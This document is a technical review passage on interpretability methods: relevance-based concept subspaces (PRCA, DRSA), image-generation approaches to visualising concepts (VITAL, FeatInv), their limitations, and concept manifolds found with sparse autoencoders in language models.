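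Other attribution methods can supply c. If activations are multiplied by the gradient, c is the gradient. With integrated gradients, c is the average gradient along a straight line from zero to the actual activations. Shapley values don't fit the formula, so Chormai and colleagues calculate them for the layer's units and use LRP only for the step from units to concepts. For integrated gradients and Shapley values, they also simplify the second pass to save computation. The concept heatmaps still sum to the score if both halves of the network output zero for a zero input, but the shares at a single pixel generally no longer sum to its ordinary value.

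### Finding the most relevant subspace

The relevance formula works for any set of perpendicular subspaces that together span the space, including ones found from activations alone. But activations can vary a lot along directions that hardly affect the score. Chormai and colleagues therefore propose principal relevant component analysis (PRCA), which looks for the subspace with the highest average relevance to a class.

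For a single direction u, the relevance of one feature vector is (u · a)(u · c). Its average over many feature vectors is uᵀE[acᵀ]u, where acᵀ is the table of products between the entries of a and those of c, and E denotes the average. Transposing the table doesn't change the result, so we can write

mean relevance = ½ uᵀΣu, with Σ = E[acᵀ + caᵀ]

To maximise this while keeping u at length 1, we subtract ½λ(uᵀu − 1) and set the derivative with respect to u to zero. This gives

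Σu = λu

so u must be an eigenvector of Σ, and its mean relevance is λ ÷ 2. The best single direction is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. For a subspace of d dimensions, PRCA takes the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. If c equals a for every feature vector, PRCA is the same as PCA without centring.

For example, if two feature vectors are (4, 1) and (2, 3), both with c = (0, 2), then only the second unit affects the score. The relevances are 2 and 6, with a mean of 4. The average feature vector is (3, 2), so Σ has the rows (0, 6) and (6, 8). Its largest eigenvalue is about 11.2.

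| Direction | Mean relevance | Mean relevance of the remaining direction |
|---|---|---|
| PRCA: (0.47, 0.88) | 5.6 | −1.6 |
| Second unit: (0, 1) | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Uncentred PCA: (0.85, 0.53) | 3.8 | 0.2 |

PCA's direction leans towards the first unit, which has the larger activations but no effect on the score. PRCA's direction leans towards the second unit, which alone determines the score, but doesn't align with it exactly. This is because tilting u slightly towards the first unit increases u · a by a larger factor than it reduces u · c. The relevance along u then exceeds the total of 4, and the remaining direction has negative relevance that offsets the excess.

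A subspace's relevance can also exceed the whole layer's total in real networks. Averaged over 50 ImageNet classes in VGG16, the whole layer had a total LRP relevance of 11.5, while PRCA's subspace had 13.6 and PCA's had 1.8. With Shapley values, the whole layer had 17.2 and PRCA's subspace had 44.7. Chormai and colleagues suggest that PRCA filters out inhibitory signals, which lower the class score and hide mildly relevant features. They also cite evidence from patch-flipping, and they may be right, but a relevance above the total is not enough to establish this. In the two-unit example, neither unit lowers the score, and the negative relevance comes entirely from the choice of axes.

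PRCA is also of little use at the final layer. If the context vector c is the same for every feature vector, Σ has at most one positive eigenvalue, so the first direction captures all the available positive relevance. Extra dimensions help only where c varies, as it does when non-linear layers follow.

### Dividing the relevance among several concepts

The direction that best supports "basketball" may combine the ball, the court and the players' shirts. Disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA), the second method from Chormai and colleagues, looks for several subspaces at once. It takes the relevance of each concept k for each sampled feature vector n and replaces negative values with zero. Calling the result R⁺ₖₙ, DRSA calculates a score for each concept,

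sₖ = √(meanₙ (R⁺ₖₙ)²)

and chooses the matrix U that solves

maximise (meanₖ √sₖ)², subject to UᵀU = I

The first formula is a soft maximum over feature vectors, because squaring gives extra weight to high values. Relevances of 4 and 0 give a score of about 2.8, while 2 and 2 give 2. DRSA therefore favours concepts that are highly relevant in a few places over ones that are mildly relevant everywhere. The second formula is a soft minimum over concepts, because the square roots penalise imbalance. Concept scores of 4 and 0 give 1, while 2 and 2 give 2. Without the soft minimum, one subspace could end up with nearly all the relevance.

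No closed formula gives the best U, so Chormai and colleagues start from a random matrix with perpendicular columns. They then alternate between changing U slightly to raise the objective and replacing it with U(UᵀU)^(−1/2) to make its columns perpendicular again. They run 5,000 rounds from each of three starting points and keep the best result. For each class they use 10,000 feature vectors, 20 from each of 500 images. The optimisation takes about ten minutes for a layer with 512 units and an hour for one with 1,536.

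DRSA with four subspaces, applied to the basketball class in VGG16, produced separate heatmaps for the court, the outfits, the faces and the ball. To pick prototypes, the researchers drew 1,000 random sets of images and kept the set with the highest DRSA objective, so that all the concepts would appear about equally.

The analyst must fix the number of subspaces and their sizes in advance. The main tests used four equal subspaces, or 128 dimensions each in a layer of 512. DRSA therefore can't show whether a concept spans two dimensions or fifty. It also assigns every direction to some concept, including directions that MCD would leave in the orthogonal complement.

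These limits make the subspaces harder to name. For zebras in VGG16, the main text describes the concepts as the animal's shape, texture and surroundings, whereas the supplement describes the four subspaces as the body, the legs, the top part of the body and "other features". The body and its top part could well be fragments of a single concept.

### Whether the subspaces should be perpendicular

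Chormai and colleagues derive two guarantees from the subspaces being perpendicular. First, the relevances of the concepts sum to the relevance of the layer, a property called completeness. Second, no concept gets a negative relevance when c points in the same direction as a, because Rₖ is then a squared length times a positive number.

MCD achieves completeness with subspaces that aren't at right angles, but the second guarantee requires right angles. For example, let a and c both be (1, 1), which makes the total relevance 2, and let the concepts be the lines through (1, 0) and (1, 0.1). The only way to split a is −9 times the first vector plus 10 times the second, so the relevances are −9 and 11. Chormai and colleagues acknowledge losing the second guarantee when they adapt the inserted layer to concept directions at other angles.

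DRSA can't simply drop the constraint either. Its objective counts positive relevance and ignores negative relevance, so without the constraint, moving two directions closer and closer together could raise the objective without limit.

Vielhaben and colleagues argue that requiring subspaces to be perpendicular distorts related concepts, as it did when they imposed this requirement on MCD. That result doesn't carry over directly to DRSA, which adjusts all its subspaces together and penalises imbalance instead of rotating finished subspaces one after another.

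The geometric objection still holds. If the directions for brown hair and black hair are 45 degrees apart, DRSA has to put them either in the same subspace, where only their position within it distinguishes them, or in two subspaces that each partly capture the other colour. An analyst who already has subspaces from MCD can avoid this problem by keeping them and replacing w with c in MCD's relevance formula. DRSA is more useful to someone who has no subspaces yet and wants them to reflect one class's predictions.

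### Watermarks, butterflies and manipulated heatmaps

Chormai and colleagues demonstrate three uses, the first of which is removing a spurious cue. VGG16 recognises cartons partly by watermarks of Chinese characters, because these appear in some of its training pictures. When the researchers used DRSA to divide the evidence for "carton" into four subspaces, the heatmap for one of them clearly highlighted the watermarks. They then checked 100 other carton pictures, 42 of which had a watermark. Ranking the pictures by the relevance of that subspace placed a random watermarked picture above a random clean one 91 per cent of the time. An older method that clusters whole heatmaps reached at most 84 per cent.

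To correct the prediction, they subtract from the carton score only the amount by which the subspace's relevance exceeds its average on carton pictures, because the subspace also contains contributions unrelated to watermarks, many of them negative. They tested this on cartons and four classes that VGG16 confuses with them: crates, envelopes, packets and safes. Adding watermarks to a quarter of the non-carton pictures reduced accuracy from about 82 to 76 per cent, and the subtraction recovered 3.6 points. Retraining the last layer on artificially watermarked pictures recovered 4.8 points but required making those pictures first. The subtraction also doesn't change the scores of other classes, which matters if units that respond to watermarks also help the network recognise whiskers and webs.

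The next use compares six butterfly classes in NFNet-F0, using eight DRSA subspaces at an early layer. The researchers link a subspace to a class if the 75th percentile of its relevance for that class is higher than the 85th percentile for all six classes together. This rule produced ten links. Monarchs and admirals share a subspace for white dots. Monarchs are also linked to a subspace for orange and black wing texture, and admirals to one for a prominent orange pattern. Ringlets and sulphurs share a subspace for yellow surfaces.

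Two classes can share a subspace without sharing a concept in the ordinary sense. Monarchs and admirals could use different directions within the "white dots" subspace, just as laptops and remote controls have different kinds of button. Comparing the projected context vectors, Uₖᵀc, for the two classes would show whether their directions differ.

The last use concerns deliberately manipulated heatmaps. An image can be altered so that its LRP heatmap resembles that of an unrelated image, even though the altered image looks the same and gets nearly the same prediction. Chormai and colleagues did this to 50 pictures of Tibetan terriers in VGG16. They then split each manipulated heatmap into the relevance that passes through the first PRCA direction, fitted on unaltered training images, and the remainder. The first part was closer to the original heatmap than to the false one. The remainder showed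 the false pattern, along with parts of the original pattern with their sign reversed.

Adding more PRCA directions brought the false pattern into the first part as well, so a single direction worked better here than a larger subspace. The test covered one class in one network. The manipulation targeted the ordinary heatmap, so the result doesn't show that PRCA would withstand an attacker who targeted the PRCA direction.

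### Later versions and transformers

*Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) adapts PRCA to knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to imitate a large "teacher". A student that needs to recognise only a few classes doesn't have to copy everything in the teacher's layers, so the paper's method, SubDistill, uses PRCA to choose which directions the student should copy.

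SubDistill replaces the score of one class with the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two top classes, so relevance now measures what separates them. It also subtracts the average activation, which moves the point of comparison from zero to the average input. With ã for the centred activations, the new objective is

maximise E[(Uᵀã) · (Uᵀc)] + (1/β) E|Uᵀã|² + β E|Uᵀc|²

The first term comes from PRCA. The second favours directions along which the activations vary, and the third favours directions along which the context vector is large. These two terms make the solution more stable, and β sets the balance between them. When β is close to zero, the second term dominates and the method becomes ordinary PCA.

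With a vision transformer as the teacher, students trained with SubDistill reached 90.8 per cent accuracy on types of truck, compared with 87.6 per cent for the best rival method. Little of SubDistill's advantage seems to come from relevance. In six tests with convolutional teachers, the researchers replaced PRCA with PCA and kept everything else the same. PRCA was ahead in five tests by 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points and behind in the sixth by 2. The experiments show that PRCA can run on a transformer, but accuracy doesn't measure whether its directions correspond to concepts people would recognise.

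*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) describes a related method for transformers, reader-writer PCA, which also finds directions by solving an eigenvector problem. A transformer's layers communicate through a shared vector called the residual stream. Its attention heads, which move information between positions in the input, read from this vector and write to it. Reader-writer PCA builds its matrix from the weights that the heads use for reading and writing, and each eigenvalue measures how much of the coupling between heads runs along one direction. The method aims to find a few directions that are critical for induction, the ability to continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. It uses no activations, so it gives the same subspace for every text. To attribute a prediction on a particular text to that subspace, an analyst would still need the activations and a context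 vector for that text.

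## Generating images of a concept

Prototypes show a concept together with whatever usually appears alongside it. If every prototype of a "wheel" concept includes a road, we can't tell from the pictures whether the road is part of the concept. A generated image can help, because a search that starts from noise is unlikely to add a road unless the road activates the concept.

Activation maximisation changes an image's pixels to increase the projection of the network's activations onto a single direction. To use it on a subspace, the analyst must first choose which quantity to increase.

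### Why maximising length shows only one position

The obvious choice is the length of the concept part, |φ₁(x)|, at one cell of the grid. In a plane with perpendicular unit vectors e₁ and e₂, each position has an angle θ and a direction u(θ) = cos θ e₁ + sin θ e₂. The length of a vector in the plane equals its largest projection on any of these directions, so

maxₓ [ |φ₁(x)| − R(x) ] = max_θ maxₓ [ φ₁(x) · u(θ) − R(x) ]

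where R is the penalty on unnatural images. Maximising the length is therefore equivalent to running a separate search for every position and keeping only the best result. Suppose the best scores in a hue plane are 10.2 for red, 10.0 for green and 9.9 for blue. The analyst gets a red image, although the network expresses green and blue almost as strongly. The penalty affects these scores too, so red may win only because R happens to penalise red images less.

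Real searches climb from a starting image in small steps, so they don't compare all the positions. The gradient of |φ₁| equals the gradient of the projection of φ₁ onto its current direction. If the starting noise leans slightly towards red, every step makes the image redder. Different samples of noise produce similar activations, so they may all lean the same way. This could be why repeated searches from random noise so often end in the same image.

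### Searching at several angles

To see the other positions, the analyst can run one search at each of several fixed angles, such as eight angles spaced 45 degrees apart. The simplest objective is the projection φ₁(x) · u(θ), but this can give a higher score to an image at the wrong position. If the target direction is (1, 0), an image with a concept part of (10, 10) scores 10 despite being 45 degrees off target, while an image with a concept part of (6, 0) scores only 6.

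Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, found it helpful to multiply the projection by a power of the cosine similarity, which gives more weight to the angle. Applied to a concept plane, their objective becomes

x̂(θ) = arg maxₓ [ |φ₁(x)| cosⁿ⁺¹ δ − R(x) ]

where δ is the angle between φ₁(x) and u(θ), and n sets how much the angle matters. With n = 0, this is the ordinary projection. With n = 2, (10, 10) scores 5 and (6, 0) scores 6, so the search prefers the part that points the right way. An even n is safer, because with an odd n the power is even and the position opposite the target scores as well as the target itself.

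A sweep can still mislead if the concept subspaces aren't perpendicular. In the four-dimensional example from earlier sections, concept A is the plane of the first two axes and concept B is the line through (0, 1, 1, 0). The split gives A a second coordinate of φ₂ − φ₃, where φ₂ and φ₃ are the second and third coordinates of the feature vector. A search can strengthen A by lowering φ₃, but this also removes B or makes its part negative, so the resulting image partly shows the absence of B. The analyst can prevent this by adding a penalty on changes in the other concept parts.

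The sweep also produces an image for every angle, whether or not real inputs reach it. If real activations cover only the warm half of the hue circle, for example, the searches still produce images for the other half. It makes sense to plot the angles of real concept parts next to the images, so that readers can see which angles have no real examples.

Sweeps stop being practical beyond a few dimensions. Vielhaben and colleagues' subspaces in ResNet50 had 44 dimensions on average. Trying just one positive and one negative value for each of 44 coordinates would produce about 18 trillion combinations. Real activations occupy a tiny fraction of these, so they are a better guide to which positions to visualise.

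### Starting from clusters of real activations

*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) visualises single units, such as the "bell pepper" output of an early image classifier, which has to respond to red, green and yellow peppers. An ordinary search tends to mix fragments of these into one image, so the paper uses real images to choose the starting points of the search.

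The method records 4,096 activations at a late layer for each of the roughly 1,300 training images of a class. PCA reduces each image's activations to 50 numbers, and t-SNE uses these to arrange the images on a flat map, with similar images close together. K-means then divides the map into ten clusters. For each cluster, the method averages the pixels of the 15 images nearest the centre and starts activation maximisation from that blurred average instead of noise.

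The searches for "bell pepper" produced images of a single red pepper, several red ones, yellow ones, and green ones on the plant. For "grocery store", they produced images of rows of fruit, a cashier and a shop front. For some of the fruit images, the classifier ranked "custard apple" or "fig" first and "grocery store" second. The method also works for units inside the network, using the 1,000 validation images that activate a unit most.

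Only the starting image differs between searches, so the variety in the final images comes from the clusters. Each final image excites the unit, which is reasonable evidence that the unit responds to that type of input. But the colours and layout may be left over from the averaged starting image, so they are weaker evidence about what is necessary to excite the unit.

For a concept subspace, the analyst can cluster the directions of the concept parts, φ₁ ÷ |φ₁|, after leaving out very short ones. Clustering the whole activations, as Nguyen and colleagues did, could put red cars and red flowers in different clusters when the concept is hue. The search can then maximise the length of the concept part, because each step pushes that part further in its current direction, so an image that starts green tends to stay green.

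Carter and colleagues introduced the activation atlas, which covers a whole layer instead of one unit. They ran a million images through InceptionV1 and kept the feature vector from one random cell of each image. They used UMAP, a technique similar to t-SNE, to arrange the vectors on a flat map, then divided the map into a grid. They averaged the vectors in each square and generated an image for each average with the angle-weighted objective. On the resulting map, animal heads, fur, legs, ground and water blend into one another.

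An atlas of one concept would use concept parts in place of whole feature vectors. If the concept is a plane, its angle and strength give a flat map, so UMAP is unnecessary. In larger subspaces, a flat map distorts distances, and its layout depends on the settings of UMAP or t-SNE. Carter and colleagues traced paths across their atlas that seemed to follow a property, such as the number of people in view, but they warn that a smooth path on the map may not be smooth in activation space.

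If a square of the atlas contains both red and cyan, their average is close to grey, so the generated image shows a position that neither group of inputs has. Smaller squares reduce this risk but contain fewer activations. An atlas also omits anything missing from the sample, although Carter and colleagues found that 100,000 activations were often enough.

### Matching real activations instead of maximising

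Images from activation maximisation often repeat the same fragment, because every extra eye or wheel raises the activation. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) instead optimises an image until each unit's activations have the same distribution over the grid as in about 50 real reference images.

VITAL compares two distributions of activations by sorting them. Suppose a unit has activations of 5, 1 and 3 at three cells of the generated image, and 2, 8 and 4 in a reference image. VITAL assigns the reference's largest value to the cell with the largest activation, the second largest to the cell with the second largest, and so on, which gives targets of 8, 2 and 4. The loss is the mean squared difference, here about 3.7, and its gradient shows how to change the pixels. With several references, VITAL sorts the activations from each one and averages the sorted lists. It repeats this for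 every unit in several layers.

An image full of eyes now scores badly, because the network's eye detectors are active in too many cells. However, the sorted lists don't record where each activation occurred. This helps explain why VITAL has trouble with complex arrangements, such as the parts of an ambulance.

For a unit inside the network, matching all the activations would also reproduce the background that the reference images share. VITAL therefore uses LRP to calculate each activation's relevance to the unit, multiplies the activation by that relevance, and matches the products. VITAL can also visualise a concept direction v, which it takes, along with its reference images, from CRAFT, a concept discovery method. The direction is not a unit, so LRP has no obvious place to start. In each image, VITAL therefore finds the cell whose feature vector has the highest cosine similarity to v,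 uses v as the starting relevance there, and runs LRP back to the earlier layers.

VITAL's images look much more natural than those of older methods. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, recognised the class in 67 per cent of VITAL's images for ResNet50, compared with 13 per cent for the earlier method MACO and 69 per cent for real images. In tests on 90 inner units, a VITAL image activated the unit more strongly than a real image from the unit's top 50 about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for MACO. The evidence for concept directions is limited to example images, such as those for a rabbit's face, ears and fur.

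VITAL's images depend heavily on the choice of references. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 images from other classes to the reference set, CLIP's recognition rate fell to 47 per cent. ResNet50 still classified 99.9 per cent of the generated images correctly, so its output did not reveal the problem. Because VITAL's images partly summarise the references, agreement between the two is not independent evidence of what a concept is.

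VITAL has no version for subspaces, but its steps suggest what one would need. The analyst could choose the cell with the longest concept part and start LRP from the direction of that part, φ₁ ÷ |φ₁|, instead of from a fixed v. The references would also have to share a position in the subspace. For example, a hue concept might have one unit with an activation of 8 everywhere in red images and 0 in cyan ones, and another with the reverse. If half the references are red and half cyan, VITAL averages the sorted lists and gives both units a target of 4, which matches neither colour.

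Clustering the references keeps the generated images from collapsing into one type. In one experiment, Görgün and colleagues divided the training images of each of three classes into ten clusters and, for each cluster, generated an image from the 50 images nearest its centre. The generated images spread across the clusters. A subspace version could do the same with clusters of concept parts.

### Generating an image from a feature map

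All these methods optimise pixels directly. *FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) instead trains a generator that turns a classifier's feature map into an image. The trained generator can take a map from a real photograph or a map in which the analyst has edited a concept.

The generator is a diffusion model, which produces a picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. Neukirch and colleagues use MiniSD, a ready-made model that normally works from a text description. They keep its weights fixed and attach a ControlNet, which is a trainable copy of some of the model's blocks. The ControlNet takes the feature map as input and adds its output to that of the original blocks. Every image uses the same text description, which only specifies a high-quality picture.

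A feature map has to fit the diffusion model's internal grid. For ResNet50, bilinear upsampling enlarges the 7 by 7 grid to 32 by 32, then a small convolutional network converts the 2,048 numbers in each cell to 320. The ControlNet learns from ImageNet pictures paired with their feature maps. Training takes about two days on two graphics processors, and each classifier and layer needs its own generator.

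FeatInv generates an image with nearly the same feature map as the original photograph, but doesn't aim to recover the photograph exactly. Many images meet this condition, and the starting noise determines which one the generator returns. InversionView similarly searches for an activation's preimage (the inputs that produce it), but it generates text instead of pictures.

### Showing a concept by weakening it

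FeatInv-Viz uses the generator to show what changes in the picture when a concept becomes weaker. It starts from the split of each feature vector into concept parts, with MCD's subspaces in the published examples, and goes through the following steps:

1. At every cell, multiply the part for the chosen concept c by 0.25 and leave the other parts alone: φ′ = φ − 0.75 φ_c.
2. Pick a random seed, which fixes the starting noise, and generate one image from the original map and one from the edited map.
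3. At each pixel, calculate the distance between the two colours. If red changes by 0.3, green by 0.4 and blue not at all, the distance is 0.5.
4. Repeat with new seeds until there are five pairs, and take the median distance at each pixel.

Both images in a pair use the same seed because different noise would change the image even if the map stayed the same. The median removes changes that occur with only one or two seeds. For example, distances of 0, 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.9 give a median of 0, while 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0 give 0.5. The final map has 256 by 256 pixels, so it can follow the outline of a wing or a branch that an enlarged concept activation map would blur.

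Neukirch and colleagues demonstrated the method on four pictures of indigo buntings, a kind of blue songbird. They divided ConvNeXt's activations for this class into three subspaces. Weakening the first mainly changed the sky and background, the second the bird's head and breast, and the third the branches and leaves. The result is encouraging, but it covers one class in one network, and they give no scores for the accuracy of the maps.

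The map's outlines come from the generated images, not the original photograph, so if the generator draws the bird slightly further left, the map marks it there. An analyst should therefore show the generated pairs next to the map, which also lets readers see what replaced the weakened concept.

Scaling the whole concept part φ_c changes its length but not its direction within the concept's subspace. For a hue concept, the map could therefore show that colour matters on the bird without showing which colour the network encoded. The same generator could show what the direction encodes if the analyst rotated φ_c within the subspace and kept its length fixed. If rotating it from blue to red produced a red bird of the same shape, that would be good evidence that the subspace encodes colour.

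### When the edited map is unlike any real one

The generator was trained only on the feature maps of real images, so its output for an edited map may be arbitrary. Neukirch and colleagues found that weakening a concept worked better than strengthening it. They suspect that strengthening can make feature vectors longer than any in its training data.

Weakening a concept can also give a feature vector that no image could produce. Take the feature vector (3, 5, 1, 2) and suppose B is the line through (0, −2, 1, 0). B's part is then (0, −2, 1, 0) and A's part is (3, 7, 0, 0). Cutting A's part to a quarter leaves (0.75, −0.25, 1, 2), which contains a negative activation. This is impossible in ResNet50's last grid layer, which ends in a ReLU. It happens because the parts of A and B partly cancel in the second coordinate. This can happen even when the subspaces are perpendicular. If the concepts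 are the perpendicular lines through (1, 1) and (1, −1), the vector (1, 0) splits into (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), and cutting the first part to a quarter leaves (0.625, −0.375).

Another experiment suggests that edited maps can quickly leave the familiar range. Neukirch and colleagues blended the ConvNeXt maps of two photographs in different proportions, generated an image from each blend, and passed each image back through ConvNeXt to get a new map. The new map matched the blend least well when the proportions were about equal. They conclude that averaging two maps is not, in general, a well-defined operation, although some blends produced images that sensibly combined one photograph's object with the other's background.

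The same check would work for concepts. After generating an image from the edited map, the analyst can measure the image's concept parts and see whether the chosen part has fallen to about a quarter while the others have stayed the same. If not, the pixel differences don't show the intended edit.

### How much of the picture comes from the diffusion model

A diffusion model has learned a lot about what photographs look like, so it can fill in detail that the classifier has discarded. Görgün and colleagues object that generative models in general make it unclear which parts of a picture come from the network under study.

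Neukirch and colleagues tested their generators on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, ten from each class. They compared each photograph's feature map with that of its reconstruction, cell by cell. They also checked whether the classifier's top prediction for the photograph was among its top five for the reconstruction. As a baseline, they gave MiniSD the name of a class and its broader category, such as "tench" and "cyprinid", but no feature map, and checked whether the classifier recognised the class in the resulting images. The table gives top-1 figures in brackets.

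| Classifier | Median cosine similarity of feature vectors | Top-5 agreement for reconstructions | Top-5 accuracy for images from class names |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.40 | 87% (63%) | 89% (68%) |
| ConvNeXt | 0.61 | 94% (76%) | 92% (71%) |
| SwinV2 | 0.57 | 95% (81%) | 93% (72%) |

The last two columns measure slightly different things, since reconstructions have to match the classifier's prediction and baseline images have to match the class name, but the top-5 figures are nearly the same. High agreement therefore shows that the generator preserves the class, but not that it preserves the details. The top-1 figures are higher for the reconstructions with ConvNeXt and SwinV2, by 5 and 9 points, and lower with ResNet50.

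Tests with other classifiers support the same conclusion. ResNet50's top five predictions included its original prediction for 94 per cent of the images generated from SwinV2's feature maps, but for only 87 per cent of those generated from its own feature maps. Neukirch and colleagues take this transfer between classifiers as a sign of robustness, and the images are indeed unlikely to be merely exploiting quirks of one network. However, the transfer also means that agreement is weak evidence of what a particular network represents.

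The cosine similarities are better evidence of detail. When the generator received only the average of the feature vectors over the grid, the similarities were just 0.09 to 0.18, so the full maps clearly add information. The reconstructions for ConvNeXt and SwinV2 also resemble the photographs in layout, colour and fine detail. Those for ResNet50 keep the layout but often change the colours and textures.

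But at a cosine similarity of 0.61, a typical reconstructed feature vector still points about 52 degrees away from the original. In the four-dimensional example with B at (0, 1, 1, 0), reducing A's part of (3, 5, 1, 2) to a quarter turns the vector by 27 degrees, and doing the same to B's part turns it by 8 degrees. The generator's usual error may be larger than the edit that FeatInv-Viz is meant to show. Using the same seed for both images in a pair helps only if the error is about the same in both.

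Missing detail is just as hard to interpret. If a reconstruction of a zebra lacks stripes, the cause may be the generator rather than the classifier. The average feature vector contains everything these classifiers use for their predictions, yet images generated from it kept the predicted class in the top five less than half the time, so the generator failed to use information that was available. Similarly, replacing the small convolutional network with a more flexible design cut top-5 agreement for SwinV2 from 95 to 79 per cent, even though the feature maps were the same.

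If a detail changes between images generated from different seeds, the generator did not take it from the map, but a detail that stays the same could come from either the map or the diffusion model, which may draw every indigo bunting blue. FeatInv-Viz may also miss a concept because the diffusion model fills in details it has learned to expect. If the analyst weakens "beak" but the rest of the map still indicates a bird, the generator may draw the beak anyway.

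### Whether networks process generated images like real ones

An image can activate a concept strongly and still be a poor guide to how the network processes photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Don't trust your eyes*. They used ordinary activation maximisation to generate images for the class outputs of InceptionV1, then compared the activations at every layer with those for real photographs. They scaled similarity so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

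In roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, the score was close to 0, meaning that a generated cat image was no more similar to photographs of cats than photographs of pizzas were. The similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the generated images don't explain how networks process natural images.

That conclusion is strong for a test that covered only one method and the class outputs of one network. The generated images have unusual colours and textures, so some difference in the early layers is expected. But the scores are also low in layers that respond to parts of objects, where a useful picture of a cat should have something in common with a real cat. VITAL's images should score higher because the method matches the activations of real images at several layers, but that also makes the check less informative for VITAL.

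Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone who controls a network can decide what its visualisations look like. They modified InceptionV1 so that the images generated for its class outputs were unrelated pictures, including the Mona Lisa. Its accuracy on real photographs fell from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. In a ResNet50, they made all 512 units of one layer produce nearly identical images without changing the network's accuracy. Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) cite three other papers on such manipulation in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*.

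This matters most when an auditor inspects a network that someone else trained, and much less when researchers study their own. Switching to prototypes doesn't remove the risk, because they can be manipulated too (Nanfack et al., 2024).

There is also a mathematical reason for caution. Imagine an input with two pixels, each between 0 and 1, and two possible units:

f(x) = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂  g(x) = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂

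For example, two units f and g, each with two inputs, could both be highest at (1, 1), where they equal 1, and lowest at (0, 0), where they equal 0. Activation maximisation gives the same image for both, even if f is 0.9 and g is 0.1 for the input (1, 0). Geirhos and colleagues prove that neural networks in general have this problem. For any rule that predicts a unit's activations from its highest and lowest points, there is a network for which the rule is wrong by at least half the unit's range on some input. Always guessing the midpoint of the range is never wrong by more than that.

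The proof concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that typical visualisations are misleading. A sweep through a concept plane also gives more information than a single image, because it finds the maximum in several directions. But these maxima don't show how the network responds to the weaker, mixed expressions of a concept that are common in ordinary photographs.

Even accurate generated images may add little to prototypes. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Zimmermann and others in which generated images were little better as explanations than real images that strongly activate the network. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using generated images to explore rather than to confirm, and always showing real examples with them.

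Carter and colleagues used an activation atlas to compare the classes "grey whale" and "great white shark". One of the generated images seemed to combine a shark's teeth and pink mouth with the red stitching of a baseball. The researchers guessed that the network used the same detector for both, so they pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale. The top prediction changed to "great white shark". They then tried ten patches of this kind, each on 1,000 photographs, and the prediction changed to the intended class in about two out of five cases.

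## Plotting concepts whose values lie on a curve

A concept's activations may fill only a thin part of its subspace, as the loop of hues does. An analyst who knows only the subspace can't tell which of its points correspond to real values of the concept. Researchers use the term concept manifold for a curved set of activations, which may be a circle, a bent line or a curved sheet, where each position corresponds to a value of the concept.

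Most of this research is on language models, where dates, ages and temperatures have a known order to compare a plot against. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) plotted activations from one layer of Llama-3.1-8B for prompts such as "They are 40 years old", changing only the value. Ages and temperatures fell along lines, weekdays around a circle and years along a helix. Colours formed a bowl-shaped sheet, with hue running around the bowl. One number, the year, locates a point on the helix, but the smallest flat subspace that contains a helix has three dimensions. Finding that subspace is therefore not enough to show that the values have a single order.

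### When several dimensions make one feature

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, proposed a test for whether a representation really needs more than one dimension. They define a feature as a function that assigns a point with d coordinates to every input on which it is active. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits its coordinates into two sets, a and b, that meet at least one of these conditions:

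- They are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a) p(b). Engels and colleagues give latitude and longitude as an example.
- The inputs form a mixture. For some inputs b is always zero, and the remaining inputs never fall in the same region. Breeds of dog would be a mixture if each breed had its own direction and no text activated two of them.

If no rotation and shift can do this, the feature is irreducible. A ring passes both tests. However we turn the axes, a point's horizontal coordinate leaves only two possible values for its vertical coordinate, so the coordinates are never independent. No straight line meets the ring at more than two points, so no line contains a noticeable share of the inputs.

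Real activations are too noisy for a yes-or-no test of whether a feature is irreducible, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. For the separability index, they try 1,000 rotations of a two-dimensional plot, estimate the mutual information between the axes at each, and take the lowest value. A high index means that the axes depend on each other at every rotation. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits into a narrow band around any line, so a low value suggests that the feature is irreducible.

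The scores are needed even for perfect data if the concept has few values. Seven isolated points, one for each weekday, fail the strict definition because a line through any two of them separates those two from the rest. But a narrow band can hold only two of seven evenly spaced points, or 29 per cent, so the mixture index is fairly low.

Both scores also depend on the sample of texts. Latitude and longitude are independent for points scattered over a rectangular map, but real towns aren't spread that way, so a sample of place names could make the pair look irreducible. The definition describes how activations are distributed and doesn't establish what the network does with them.

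### Finding the dictionary entries that share a ring

Engels and colleagues looked for irreducible features with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which approximate an activation x as a sum:

x ≈ Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ, with zᵢ ≥ 0 and most zᵢ equal to zero

Here dᵢ is the direction of dictionary entry i and zᵢ is how active that entry is. Training penalises every extra active entry. To rebuild a ring from only two entries, the SAE would have to activate both for nearly every point. With more entries, it can place directions all around the ring and activate only those near each point. Engels and colleagues confirmed this on artificial points from one circle. With ten entries, the SAE's directions spread out around the circle, and each point activated only some of the entries.

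Neighbouring entries on such a ring have similar directions, so clustering the entries by cosine similarity can find the ring. Entries on opposite sides point in opposite directions, but a chain of neighbours connects them. For GPT-2 Small, Engels and colleagues sorted about 25,000 entries into 1,000 groups by spectral clustering. For Mistral 7B, an open model from 2023, they had 65,536 entries and used a method that needed less computation. They linked each entry to its two nearest neighbours, dropped links with a cosine below 0.5, and treated each connected piece as a group, which gave about 2,700 groups.

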